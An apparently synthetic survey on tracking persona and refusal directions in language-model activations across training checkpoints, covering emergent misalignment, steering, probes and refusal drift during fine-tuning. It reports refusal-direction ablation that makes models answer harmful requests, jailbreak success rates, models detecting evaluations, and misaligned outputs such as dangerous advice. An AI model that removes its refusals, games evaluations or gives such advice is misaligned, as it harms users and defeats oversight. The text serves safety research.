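# Tracking value-relevant internal representations across training checkpoints

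## Value-relevant directions and training checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that generates text using billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of one model can differ in what they know and in how they respond to people. The later one may refuse fewer dangerous requests, flatter its users more, or give harmful advice. Researchers usually find such changes by asking both checkpoints the same questions and comparing the answers. They have also begun to compare the network's internal activity as it processes the same text. They look for patterns of activity that go with refusal, honesty, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), or playing a malicious character, and measure how strongly each pattern appears from one checkpoint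 to the next.

### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) defines the residual stream as the vector at each layer's output for a given token, which is the incoming vector plus whatever the layer computed. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

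A vector of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give the example of an "evil" character who, asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, would keep the cash and return the wallet empty. If a researcher collects activations from many answers like this and many decent ones, the two groups tend to sit in different parts of the space. The arrow from the middle of the decent group to the middle of the evil one is a candidate direction for the trait. After scaling the arrow to length one, researchers can take its dot product with a new activation to get the projection, a single number for how far the activation lies along the arrow. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the arrow to the residual stream while it writes. If the answers turn crueller, the direction influences the trait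 rather than only correlating with it.

Many traits correspond, at least approximately, to a single direction in a model's internal representations. This is an empirical finding, and no theorem requires it. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) builds on many earlier results of this kind and tracks seven directions through training, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

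### Where checkpoints come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no consistent manner as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example conversations. Next comes preference optimisation, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. This is done either through reinforcement learning against a model that predicts those judgements or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the judged pairs directly. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers, for example to mathematics problems, and rewards correct ones. OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Its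 developers published intermediate copies, or checkpoints, which allowed Moskvoretskii and colleagues to examine 17 from pretraining alone.

A model's weights often keep changing after release. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models without renaming them and that businesses fine-tune them for customer service or medical triage. Any of these changes can alter the model's behaviour on tasks very different from the one that prompted the change.

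Most of the evidence on tracking directions comes from short fine-tuning runs with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a correction to some of them. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses W + (α/r)·BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a scaling constant. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two LoRA matrices at rank r = 16 together hold 131,072, under 1% as many. Nghiem and colleagues used rank 16 on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained for two passes over 1,000 examples, and took internal measurements every ten steps, which gave 13 checkpoints per run. A developer's full post-training is longer and far more varied, so it is only a hypothesis that results from such runs apply to it.

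### Emergent misalignment

These short runs usually produce emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the original researchers. Two control models did not become broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a security class. The misalignment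 therefore seemed to come from what the insecure answers implied about the assistant that gave them.

The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It can be very small in other models. Kaplan cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.68%. Nadaf's own runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not reproduce the difference from the control. The insecure-code models gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational-code controls gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

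These rates come from a judge, a second language model that grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. Most later work follows the convention that an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Fine-tuning can damage a model, and without the coherence threshold, garbled text might be counted as misaligned. Many researchers average over the numbers the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single number it wrote. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the example of a judge that assigns 60% probability to "30" and 40% to "40", which yields a score of 34.

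The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the judge and the threshold. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judges, and with the threshold either including or excluding the boundary value, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf reports that his own judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score, which may help explain this variation. Some groups also changed the definition of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), counted only malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, which leaves out an assistant that merely says it would like more power. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, though this is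 much less of a problem when comparing checkpoints under one fixed judge.

Despite this, emergent misalignment became the standard test case for practical reasons. The training sets are public and small, and the matched controls share most of their text with the harmful versions. Behaviour can change greatly within a few hundred steps, so a laboratory with modest hardware can save checkpoints through the whole transition. Emergent misalignment also occurs in many settings. Wang and colleagues produced it with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models across thirteen training sets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They note that new demonstrations tended to reuse the original scoring, which made a small set of questions the convention.

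Domingues and colleagues also scored eight behaviours separately in their benchmark, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate differed widely on them. Comparing an internal direction that tracks one of these behaviours with the overall rate could therefore make the direction look useless, or better than it is. Misaligned answers can also occur without harmful training data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned.

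Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical still. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the effect seemed to last. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but their result weakens the case for interpreting a sudden swing in the misalignment rate as a deep change in the model.

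### Why look inside

Cost is the plainest reason. Dubiński and colleagues sample 100 answers to each of eight questions. At that rate, a run with 13 checkpoints needs 10,400 generated answers, each of which must go to a judge. For an internal reading, Nghiem and colleagues pass 115 neutral prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token of each prompt, so the model need not write anything. (They do need behavioural scores from earlier runs to calibrate the readings, a cost they pay once and spread over later runs.)

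Sampling also gives imprecise estimates of rare behaviour. Kaplan asks how to interpret a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. On 800 answers, that is a rise from about three bad answers to seven, which chance could easily produce. Even zero bad answers out of 800 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.4%. The real uncertainty is wider still, because answers to the same question resemble each other.

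The test may also miss misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt told the same model to format its answer as a Python string. An internal reading on neutral prompts might not do better, since those prompts also lack the trigger.

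A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance of ranking a random evaluation above a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that can tell the difference need not act on it, and Kaplan found that his most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. Still, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% late, so the same questions may no longer work as the same test at later checkpoints. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the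 model too often remarked that it was being tested.

Kaplan's experiment is the most direct argument for using internal readings. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. Until that share reached 90%, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, while internal trait readings changed steadily as the share rose. When he switched the reasoning off, the answers also shifted as the share rose, in close agreement with the readings. The result comes from one small model in a single-author preprint, but the internal measure detected a change that the default behavioural test missed.

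Training already computes the loss at every step, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, but this is of little help in detecting emergent misalignment. Loss falls whether a model is learning to write secure or insecure code, and it isn't measured on the unrelated questions where the harm appears. Nghiem and colleagues describe loss as largely insensitive to this kind of misalignment.

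Internal monitoring requires access to a model's weights or activations. Developers have this access, but outside evaluators of closed models and customers who use a model through an interface generally do not.

### What "value-relevant" claims

We call a direction value-relevant when its projection correlates with the expression of a trait that people care about, and when adding or removing it may change how strongly the model expresses that trait. The term does not imply that the model holds a value. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use "persona" in a similarly limited sense, to mean a behavioural disposition, and say that nobody has yet defined the term precisely.

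Gupta and colleagues usefully separate such claims by the kind of evidence behind them. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does under a given test, functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects in plausible use, and causal evidence shows why it happens. Causal evidence requires intervening on the supposed cause and ruling out other explanations, because a correlation between activations and behaviour is not enough. Wang and colleagues partly met this standard by steering GPT-4o along a "toxic persona" direction, which made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models the opposite way, which suppressed the behaviour. However, the direction that best predicts a behaviour is often different from the one that best steers it.

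A direction can also track something other than the intended concept. Gupta and colleagues tested existing deception probes (small classifiers applied to activations) on honest material and found that they often misclassified open sarcasm and lines the model was reciting as deceptive. Similarly, a direction for "evil" taken from a model instructed to act evil might respond to villainous vocabulary or to role-play in general. Steering tests reduce this concern but do not eliminate it.

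The value of tracking a direction across checkpoints depends partly on whether movement along it predicts a change in behaviour. Rao and colleagues give a reason for caution. In their first round of harmful training, the LoRA weights turned sharply at around step 200, as earlier work had led them to expect, but no such turn appeared in the later rounds. Across training, these signatures did not consistently coincide with misaligned answers.

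A direction may not measure the same thing at both checkpoints. Wang and colleagues expected the representations in their study to stay similar because the fine-tuning was brief, and they warned that longer training might require other tools. If training rotated a model's encoding of a trait by 60 degrees and changed nothing else, the projection onto the old direction would fall by half, even though the trait was as strong as before.

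## Extracting a direction and reading it at each checkpoint

A trait score is the dot product of an activation with a direction, so it can change because the activation moved or because the researchers used a different direction. To tell which happened, readers need to know how the researchers obtained the direction and from which checkpoint. Many studies build on a method called persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the method across their 17 pretraining checkpoints, and Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt its "evil" vector as a baseline for their own monitor.

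### From a description to a direction

Researchers start with a written description of the trait and turn it into pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its absence. They then put each instruction in front of the same questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five pairs and 20 questions, which gives 100 prompts that ask for the trait. A language model often drafts the instructions. Nghiem and colleagues edited Claude Haiku's drafts by hand, while *PERSONA* (2026) automates the whole step and reports that the vectors work well whichever model writes the prompts. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead gave them a description of a man called Alex, who either enjoys causing suffering or wants to help, and had them continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

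The model answers each prompt, and a judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only answers that scored above 50 on both. Without this filter, ordinary answers from a model that ignored the instruction would end up in the evil group and make the two groups look more alike than they are. In OLMo-3, 72% of the generated pairs passed when the prompt described Alex, but only 28% when it asked for a story and 14% when it asked for a dialogue. The researchers could not build a direction at the earliest checkpoints because the outputs were incoherent or did not express the trait. When few answers pass at a checkpoint, its direction is computed from a smaller and possibly unusual sample.

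The researchers then record the residual stream at one layer for every token of each remaining answer and average over the tokens, which leaves one vector per answer. *SYNC* (2026), which follows the same method, gives the reason for averaging: a persona belongs to the response as a whole and not to any single token. The last step is a subtraction:

v = (mean over answers with the trait) − (mean over answers without it), and d = v/‖v‖,

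where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Anything the two groups have in common, such as the topics of the questions, cancels. Anything else that differs between them stays in. If the evil answers are also shorter, the direction will partly encode length.

The extracted direction depends on the wording of the prompts. Nghiem and colleagues recomputed their directions from random sets of three instructions per side instead of five. The cosine between the new and the original direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.94 but fell to 0.68 in the worst case. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the instructions, the average was 0.88 and the minimum 0.65. Changing the style of the prompt affects the direction more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from a single model using descriptions, stories and dialogues. These vectors had cosines below 0.5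 with one another, although all of them made the model's output more evil. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven prompt formats on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and likewise got distinct directions that steered about equally well.

Any "evil direction" is probably one of a family of directions that overlap enough to influence the same behaviour. Anyone comparing checkpoints should therefore keep the prompts identical. They should also measure the cosine between directions extracted with two reasonable sets of prompts at one checkpoint, because a cosine of 0.8 between two checkpoints means little if paraphrasing the prompts can also produce 0.8.

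### Which token to read

*Persona Matters* (2026) lists three ways of reducing a text to one vector: averaging over the prompt, averaging over the response, and taking the last token of the prompt. It uses the response average. Nghiem and colleagues used the last prompt token for their seven directions, with 150 activations per side. The network has processed the whole prompt by that token but has not begun its reply, so the researchers need neither generated answers nor a judge. However, this method doesn't check whether the model would have followed the instruction, so a harmlessness direction obtained this way may partly encode the presence of an instruction to be harmless.

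Braun's main format is a compromise in which he appended the answer, "A" or "B", to a multiple-choice question and read the activation at that letter. The two texts in a pair therefore differed only in the letter, which expressed the behaviour.

The last prompt token makes checkpoints easier to compare because every checkpoint processes the same text, so any change in the activation comes from the weights. If each checkpoint writes its own answers, the average activation over those answers can shift because the text is different, even if the network encodes any given sentence as before. Researchers could avoid this by running one stored set of answers through every checkpoint, but they would no longer be measuring what the later model writes.

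On the other hand, a model may start its reply politely and give harmful advice three sentences later, and the last prompt token may contain no sign of that. An average over the response tokens would include the advice. The token positions used to build a direction can also differ from those used to read it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fitted directions for honesty and compassion on response averages and found that individual response tokens still separated along them, but this does not establish that the last token of a prompt would.

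### Difference in means or a logistic probe

Herbster and colleagues obtained their directions from a logistic probe instead of subtracting means. The probe estimates the probability that an activation h has the trait as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to the labelled examples. The direction is w scaled to length one, and b supplies a threshold, which a difference in means does not provide.

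A difference in means and a probe can give different directions because the first depends only on the centres of the groups, while the second also depends on how widely each group spreads. Suppose the centres differ by (1, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second variance 1, with no correlation. The difference in means weights both coordinates equally. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard formula for separating two groups, divides each gap by the variance and gives (0.25, 1), so it relies mostly on the second coordinate, where the gap is larger relative to the spread. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and a logistic probe converges to the same direction with enough data.

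*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared detection with steering on three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a continuous range of directions between a regularised version of Fisher's discriminant and the difference in means. Steering effects were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would look better only because it was applied more strongly. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger steering effect than the plain difference in means, though this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

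These results concern directions computed by formula. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, as is usual, training a logistic probe can produce a different direction, and steering with trained probes has given mixed results. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe detected errors propagating through a model's reasoning, but adding its direction changed the error rate no more than adding random directions did. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), steering with a probe direction raised the share of replies in which a small Qwen model simply acknowledged a message, when that was all the user wanted, from 65% to 98%. Herbster and colleagues' probe directions closely matched the difference in means at all layers, so the choice between the two methods hardly mattered.

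The difference in means seems the better default for tracking because it has no training settings. If the direction changes when refitted at a later checkpoint, the change cannot come from an optimiser stopping early or a penalty being too strong.

### Choosing a layer and checking by steering

Each layer has its own activations and therefore its own direction. Researchers usually choose a layer near the middle. *Persona Matters* uses one at about 50% of the model's depth. Sadeghi and Becker chose 44% in advance, and the average AUROC there was within 0.004 of the best layer in each model. The best layer for steering can be earlier. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, Herbster and colleagues found the strongest effects around layers 26 and 29.

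To steer, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replace the activation h at the chosen layer with h + c·μ·d, where μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer. A coefficient of c = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. If c is too large, the generated text becomes incoherent, so comparing layers requires a limit on how incoherent the text can be.

Nghiem and colleagues chose their layers with a steering test. For each trait and candidate layer, they generated answers to 20 new prompts with no steering, with steering towards the trait, and with steering away from it. Of four steering strengths, they used the largest that kept at least 90% of the answers coherent at every candidate layer. GPT-5-mini then compared the answers in pairs without being told which condition each came from. A difference in the expected direction scored 1, a tie 0.5, and a reversal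 or an incoherent answer 0. They chose layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, layer 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B.

On this scale, a direction with no effect would score about 0.5, or slightly less because of the incoherent answers. Llama scored 0.689 and Gemma 0.634, but Mistral scored only 0.521 (95% interval 0.473 to 0.568). The test therefore gives little evidence that Mistral's directions, averaged over the seven traits, influence its text. They might still be useful for detection, which does not require a causal effect.

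Moskvoretskii and colleagues added two controls worth copying. One was a random direction of the same length. For the other, they randomly assigned the same answers to the trait and non-trait groups before subtracting the means, to test whether any split of the data would have produced a steering effect. At five checkpoints, the real vectors changed the trait score three to ten times as much as either control.

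### From direction to score

To read a direction d at checkpoint k, researchers run a fixed set of prompts through that checkpoint, average the activations to get h_k, and compute

s_k = h_k · d.

Projecting each prompt's activations separately and averaging the results gives the same number. The score has no natural zero because activations contain a large component that is present for every prompt and may lie partly along d. Nghiem and colleagues therefore use the change from the starting model, s_k − s_0.

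The score's units are also arbitrary. The dot product of h_k with the unit vector d equals ‖h_k‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so doubling the length of every activation doubles the score even though the angle is unchanged. Activation lengths differed by a factor of about 80 among the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied. A shift of 2 would be large for an activation of length 10 and negligible for one of length 800.

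They divide the change by ‖h_0‖, the length of the starting model's average activation. This makes different models roughly comparable, but it divides every checkpoint within a run by the same number, so it doesn't correct for activations that grow during training. Dividing each score by the current length ‖h_k‖ corrects for growth because it leaves only the cosine. But that score can fall when the activation grows in directions unrelated to the trait, even if its component along d stays the same. Activation lengths varied greatly over OLMo-3's pretraining, so the choice of divisor matters more there than in a short fine-tuning run, and reporting ‖h_k‖ alongside the score is safest.

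Braun measures an activation's position along the line through the mean activations of the two groups of contrasting examples, with −1 at the mean without the trait and +1 at the mean with it. These units are easy to interpret, but recomputing the two means at each checkpoint can hide a real change. If fine-tuning moved all activations towards "evil" by the same amount, including those of the contrasting examples, the score would stay the same.

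### Three readings

With more than one checkpoint there is also more than one possible direction. Let d_0 be the unit direction from the starting model and d_k the one that the same procedure gives at checkpoint k. Studies then report one or more of three quantities, and often describe all of them as the trait or its representation "changing":

- The projection on the frozen direction, h_k·d_0, measures how far the later activations lie along the original direction.
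- The projection on the refitted direction, h_k·d_k, measures how far they lie along the direction that now separates the contrasting examples.
- The cosine between the directions, d_0·d_k, measures how much the direction has rotated. It does not involve h_k, so it contains no information about how strongly the model expresses the trait.

Nghiem and colleagues use frozen directions throughout. Moskvoretskii and colleagues refit their vectors at every checkpoint and compute cosines, but they measure each refitted vector's strength by steering with it, not by projecting activations onto it. A rising curve in one paper is therefore not evidence for or against a rising curve in the other.

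The frozen and refitted projections can even move in opposite directions. This happens in two dimensions when d_0 = (1, 0), h_0 = (2, 1), h_k = (1.5, 1.5) and d_k = (0.8, 0.6).

| Reading | Starting model | Checkpoint k |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen projection | 2 | 1.5 |
| Refitted projection | 2 | 2.1 |
| Cosine with d_0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The trait has weakened by a quarter according to the frozen reading but has become slightly stronger according to the refitted one. Normalising by the current activation length does not resolve the disagreement, because the frozen reading still falls, from 0.89 to 0.71, while the refitted one rises from 0.89 to 0.99.

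Adding and subtracting h_k·d_0 shows where the disagreement comes from:

h_k·d_k − h_0·d_0 = (h_k·d_0 − h_0·d_0) + (h_k·d_k − h_k·d_0)

= (h_k − h_0)·d_0 + h_k·(d_k − d_0).

The term (h_k − h_0)·d_0 is how far the activations moved along the old direction, which equals the change in the frozen reading. The term h_k·(d_k − d_0) is the effect of replacing the old direction with the new one while holding the activations at their later values. In the example, the movement contributes (−0.5, 0.5)·(1, 0) = −0.5 and the change of direction contributes (1.5, 1.5)·(−0.2, 0.6) = 0.6. These sum to 0.1, the rise from 2 to 2.1.

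These two numbers depend on how the change is split, so they should not be treated as the true shares of two causes. Measuring the movement along the new direction gives (h_k − h_0)·d_k = −0.1, and applying the change of direction to the old activations gives h_0·(d_k − d_0) = 0.2. The total is again 0.1, but most of the apparent weakening disappears. The two splits differ by (h_k − h_0)·(d_k − d_0), which is 0.4 here and is small only if the activations or the direction barely changed. A study that reports such a split should say which version it used.

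The direction term can also be large for reasons that have little to do with the trait. Its size can reach ‖h_k‖ times ‖d_k − d_0‖, and h_k includes a large component that is present for every prompt. If the activation has length 100, rotating the direction by only five degrees can change the reading by up to 8.7, even if the activation stays the same. Some of that rotation may be sampling noise, since refitting from generated answers gives a slightly different direction each time. Repeating the extraction several times at one checkpoint would show how much the direction varies from sampling alone.

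Researchers need behavioural scores at both checkpoints to tell whether the model in the example became more or less inclined to show the trait, because the arithmetic above cannot determine this. Steering checkpoint k with d_0 and d_k separately would show whether the old direction still has an effect. A frozen reading takes much less work because it needs no new contrasting examples, and in a short LoRA run the direction may well rotate so little that refitting would add mostly noise. A frozen reading cannot test that assumption because it does not use d_k, but researchers can check it by refitting at the final checkpoint of a few runs, or by fitting a map between the two activation spaces before they compare scores.

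## The refusal direction under further fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning often weakens refusal, even when the new training data is harmless. A single direction in the residual stream controls much of a model's refusal behaviour, so refusal is a good test of whether behaviour changes when a direction rotates.

### The 2024 finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer. They read the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that follow the user's instruction and open the model's reply. From the many candidate directions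 this gave, they kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

The refusal direction, a unit vector r, can be removed from a model by replacing each activation x with x − (r·x)r at every layer and token. After this change, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

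The researchers also edited the models' weights to remove the refusal direction. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied 79% of the time. The edited Llama 2 7B complied 23% of the time with its default system prompt and 80% without it, so the system prompt also affected whether that model refused.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were distinct, though the ones for safety refusals resembled one another, and steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions that can all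 control refusal. A refitted direction could therefore move within such a cone while the model refused as often as before.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The 2024 method compares harmful with harmless instructions. Because a well-behaved chat model also refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, the resulting direction could encode either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two using harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

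For each mistake, the researchers checked whether the activation was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or the average for answered harmless ones. Harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the refused harmful average at the last token of the user's instruction, but closer to the answered harmless average at the last template token. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Deleting the template tokens reduced Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

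A steering experiment gave causal evidence. The researchers took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. The right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the models answer "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No".

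Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. Tracking only that signal would therefore miss a model that still recognised dangerous requests but had begun to answer them. Tracking refusal alone would detect the change, but not whether the model had also stopped recognising harm. If the harmfulness signal survives, a developer can use it to block requests. A detector that the researchers built this way performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier. One pass through the prompt supplies both readings, so there is little reason to track only one.

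The separation also complicates refitting. The 2024 method sorts prompts by whether they are harmful, without checking whether the model refuses them. Once a model starts answering harmful requests, the refitted "refusal direction" is partly a difference between two groups of prompts that the model answers. Suppose the original difference in means is (10, 2), where the first number encodes refusal and the second harmfulness. If fine-tuning removes nine-tenths of the refusal part and leaves the harmfulness part unchanged, the new difference is (1, 2). The cosine between the two is 0.61, although the model still encodes both concepts along the same axes. A low cosine can therefore be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause.

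### Drift during instruction tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, repeatedly refitted the refusal direction while fine-tuning chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained rank-8 LoRA matrices for ten epochs (passes over the data) on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint and layer, they took the difference in means at the last prompt token and computed its cosine similarity with the starting model's direction.

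The refusal direction drifted in all three models. It shifted most in the first epoch and much less over the last five. Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start of training causes large weight updates, which turn the direction sharply. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers.

Safety fell sharply during the same training. The researchers tested the models on six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. Llama 2's average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61%. This is only a correlation, since fine-tuning changes almost everything in a model.

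### Holding the projection in place

To test whether the drift contributed to the loss of safety, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + α · Σ |r·x_t − r·x_0|.

Here L_task is the usual loss on the training answers, r is the refusal direction, and x_0 and x_t are a token's activations at the start and at step t. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers, and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages changes in the frozen projection. The refitted directions also ended up closer to the original ones, although the penalty doesn't act on the cosine directly.

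A light penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) preserved some safety, while a strong one (α of 1 or 2) preserved more, but the models learned less about reasoning. The researchers therefore also tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs followed by ordinary fine-tuning, both with and without 1,000 safety examples in the training data. The table gives the average attack success rates.

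| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early penalty and safety data | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The light penalty prevented 59% of the rise in Llama 2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in Llama 3. The strong early penalty prevented 74%, 71% and 51% respectively. The last row combines two treatments, and safety data alone brought Llama 2 down to 35.3%. In every penalised run in the table, accuracy on the reasoning test stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings put the first four rows in the same order for each model, so the benefit wasn't limited to stock phrases.

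The penalty also helped when the training data included 100 examples of obeying harmful instructions. In Llama 2, the strong early version reduced attack success from 67.1% to 39.8%. The light penalty worked less well when applied only to the last layer than when applied to all layers. In Llama 2 on the original data, attack success was 48.3% with the last layer alone and 28.8% with all layers.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the training themselves. The models and data were the same, so the added penalty probably caused most of the difference in safety. The unchanged reasoning scores make it unlikely that the penalised models were safer only because they had learned less. The strong early version needed extra epochs, about four for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen2, but ordinary fine-tuning for the same total length made safety worse.

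The experiment doesn't prove that rotation of the refusal direction caused the loss. Du and colleagues didn't try the same penalty on a random direction, which would have shown whether limiting movement along any direction has a similar effect. The penalty also stabilised both the frozen projection and the refitted direction, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A rival method, SWAT, held Llama 3's attack success to 31.4%, lower than the strong early penalty did, without using the refusal direction. It concentrates learning in parts of the network that can change with little loss of safety.

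### A survey of public fine-tunes

If rotation reliably indicated lost safety, it should also appear in models that other people have fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 20 public models with the official chat models of their families. Eight were from the Llama 3.2 1B family, and four each were from Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B. The sample is not random, because the researchers chose well-documented models trained in varied ways, including some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals.

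They refitted the refusal direction at one middle layer of each model. Its cosine with the official model's direction ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the small Llama models and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the small Qwen models. They then correlated these cosines with the number of points each model had lost on the average of four scores for safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability. The rank correlation would be −1 if models with lower cosines had always lost more points. It was −0.23 for the 12 small models and between about −0.3 and 0.3 for all 20 models.

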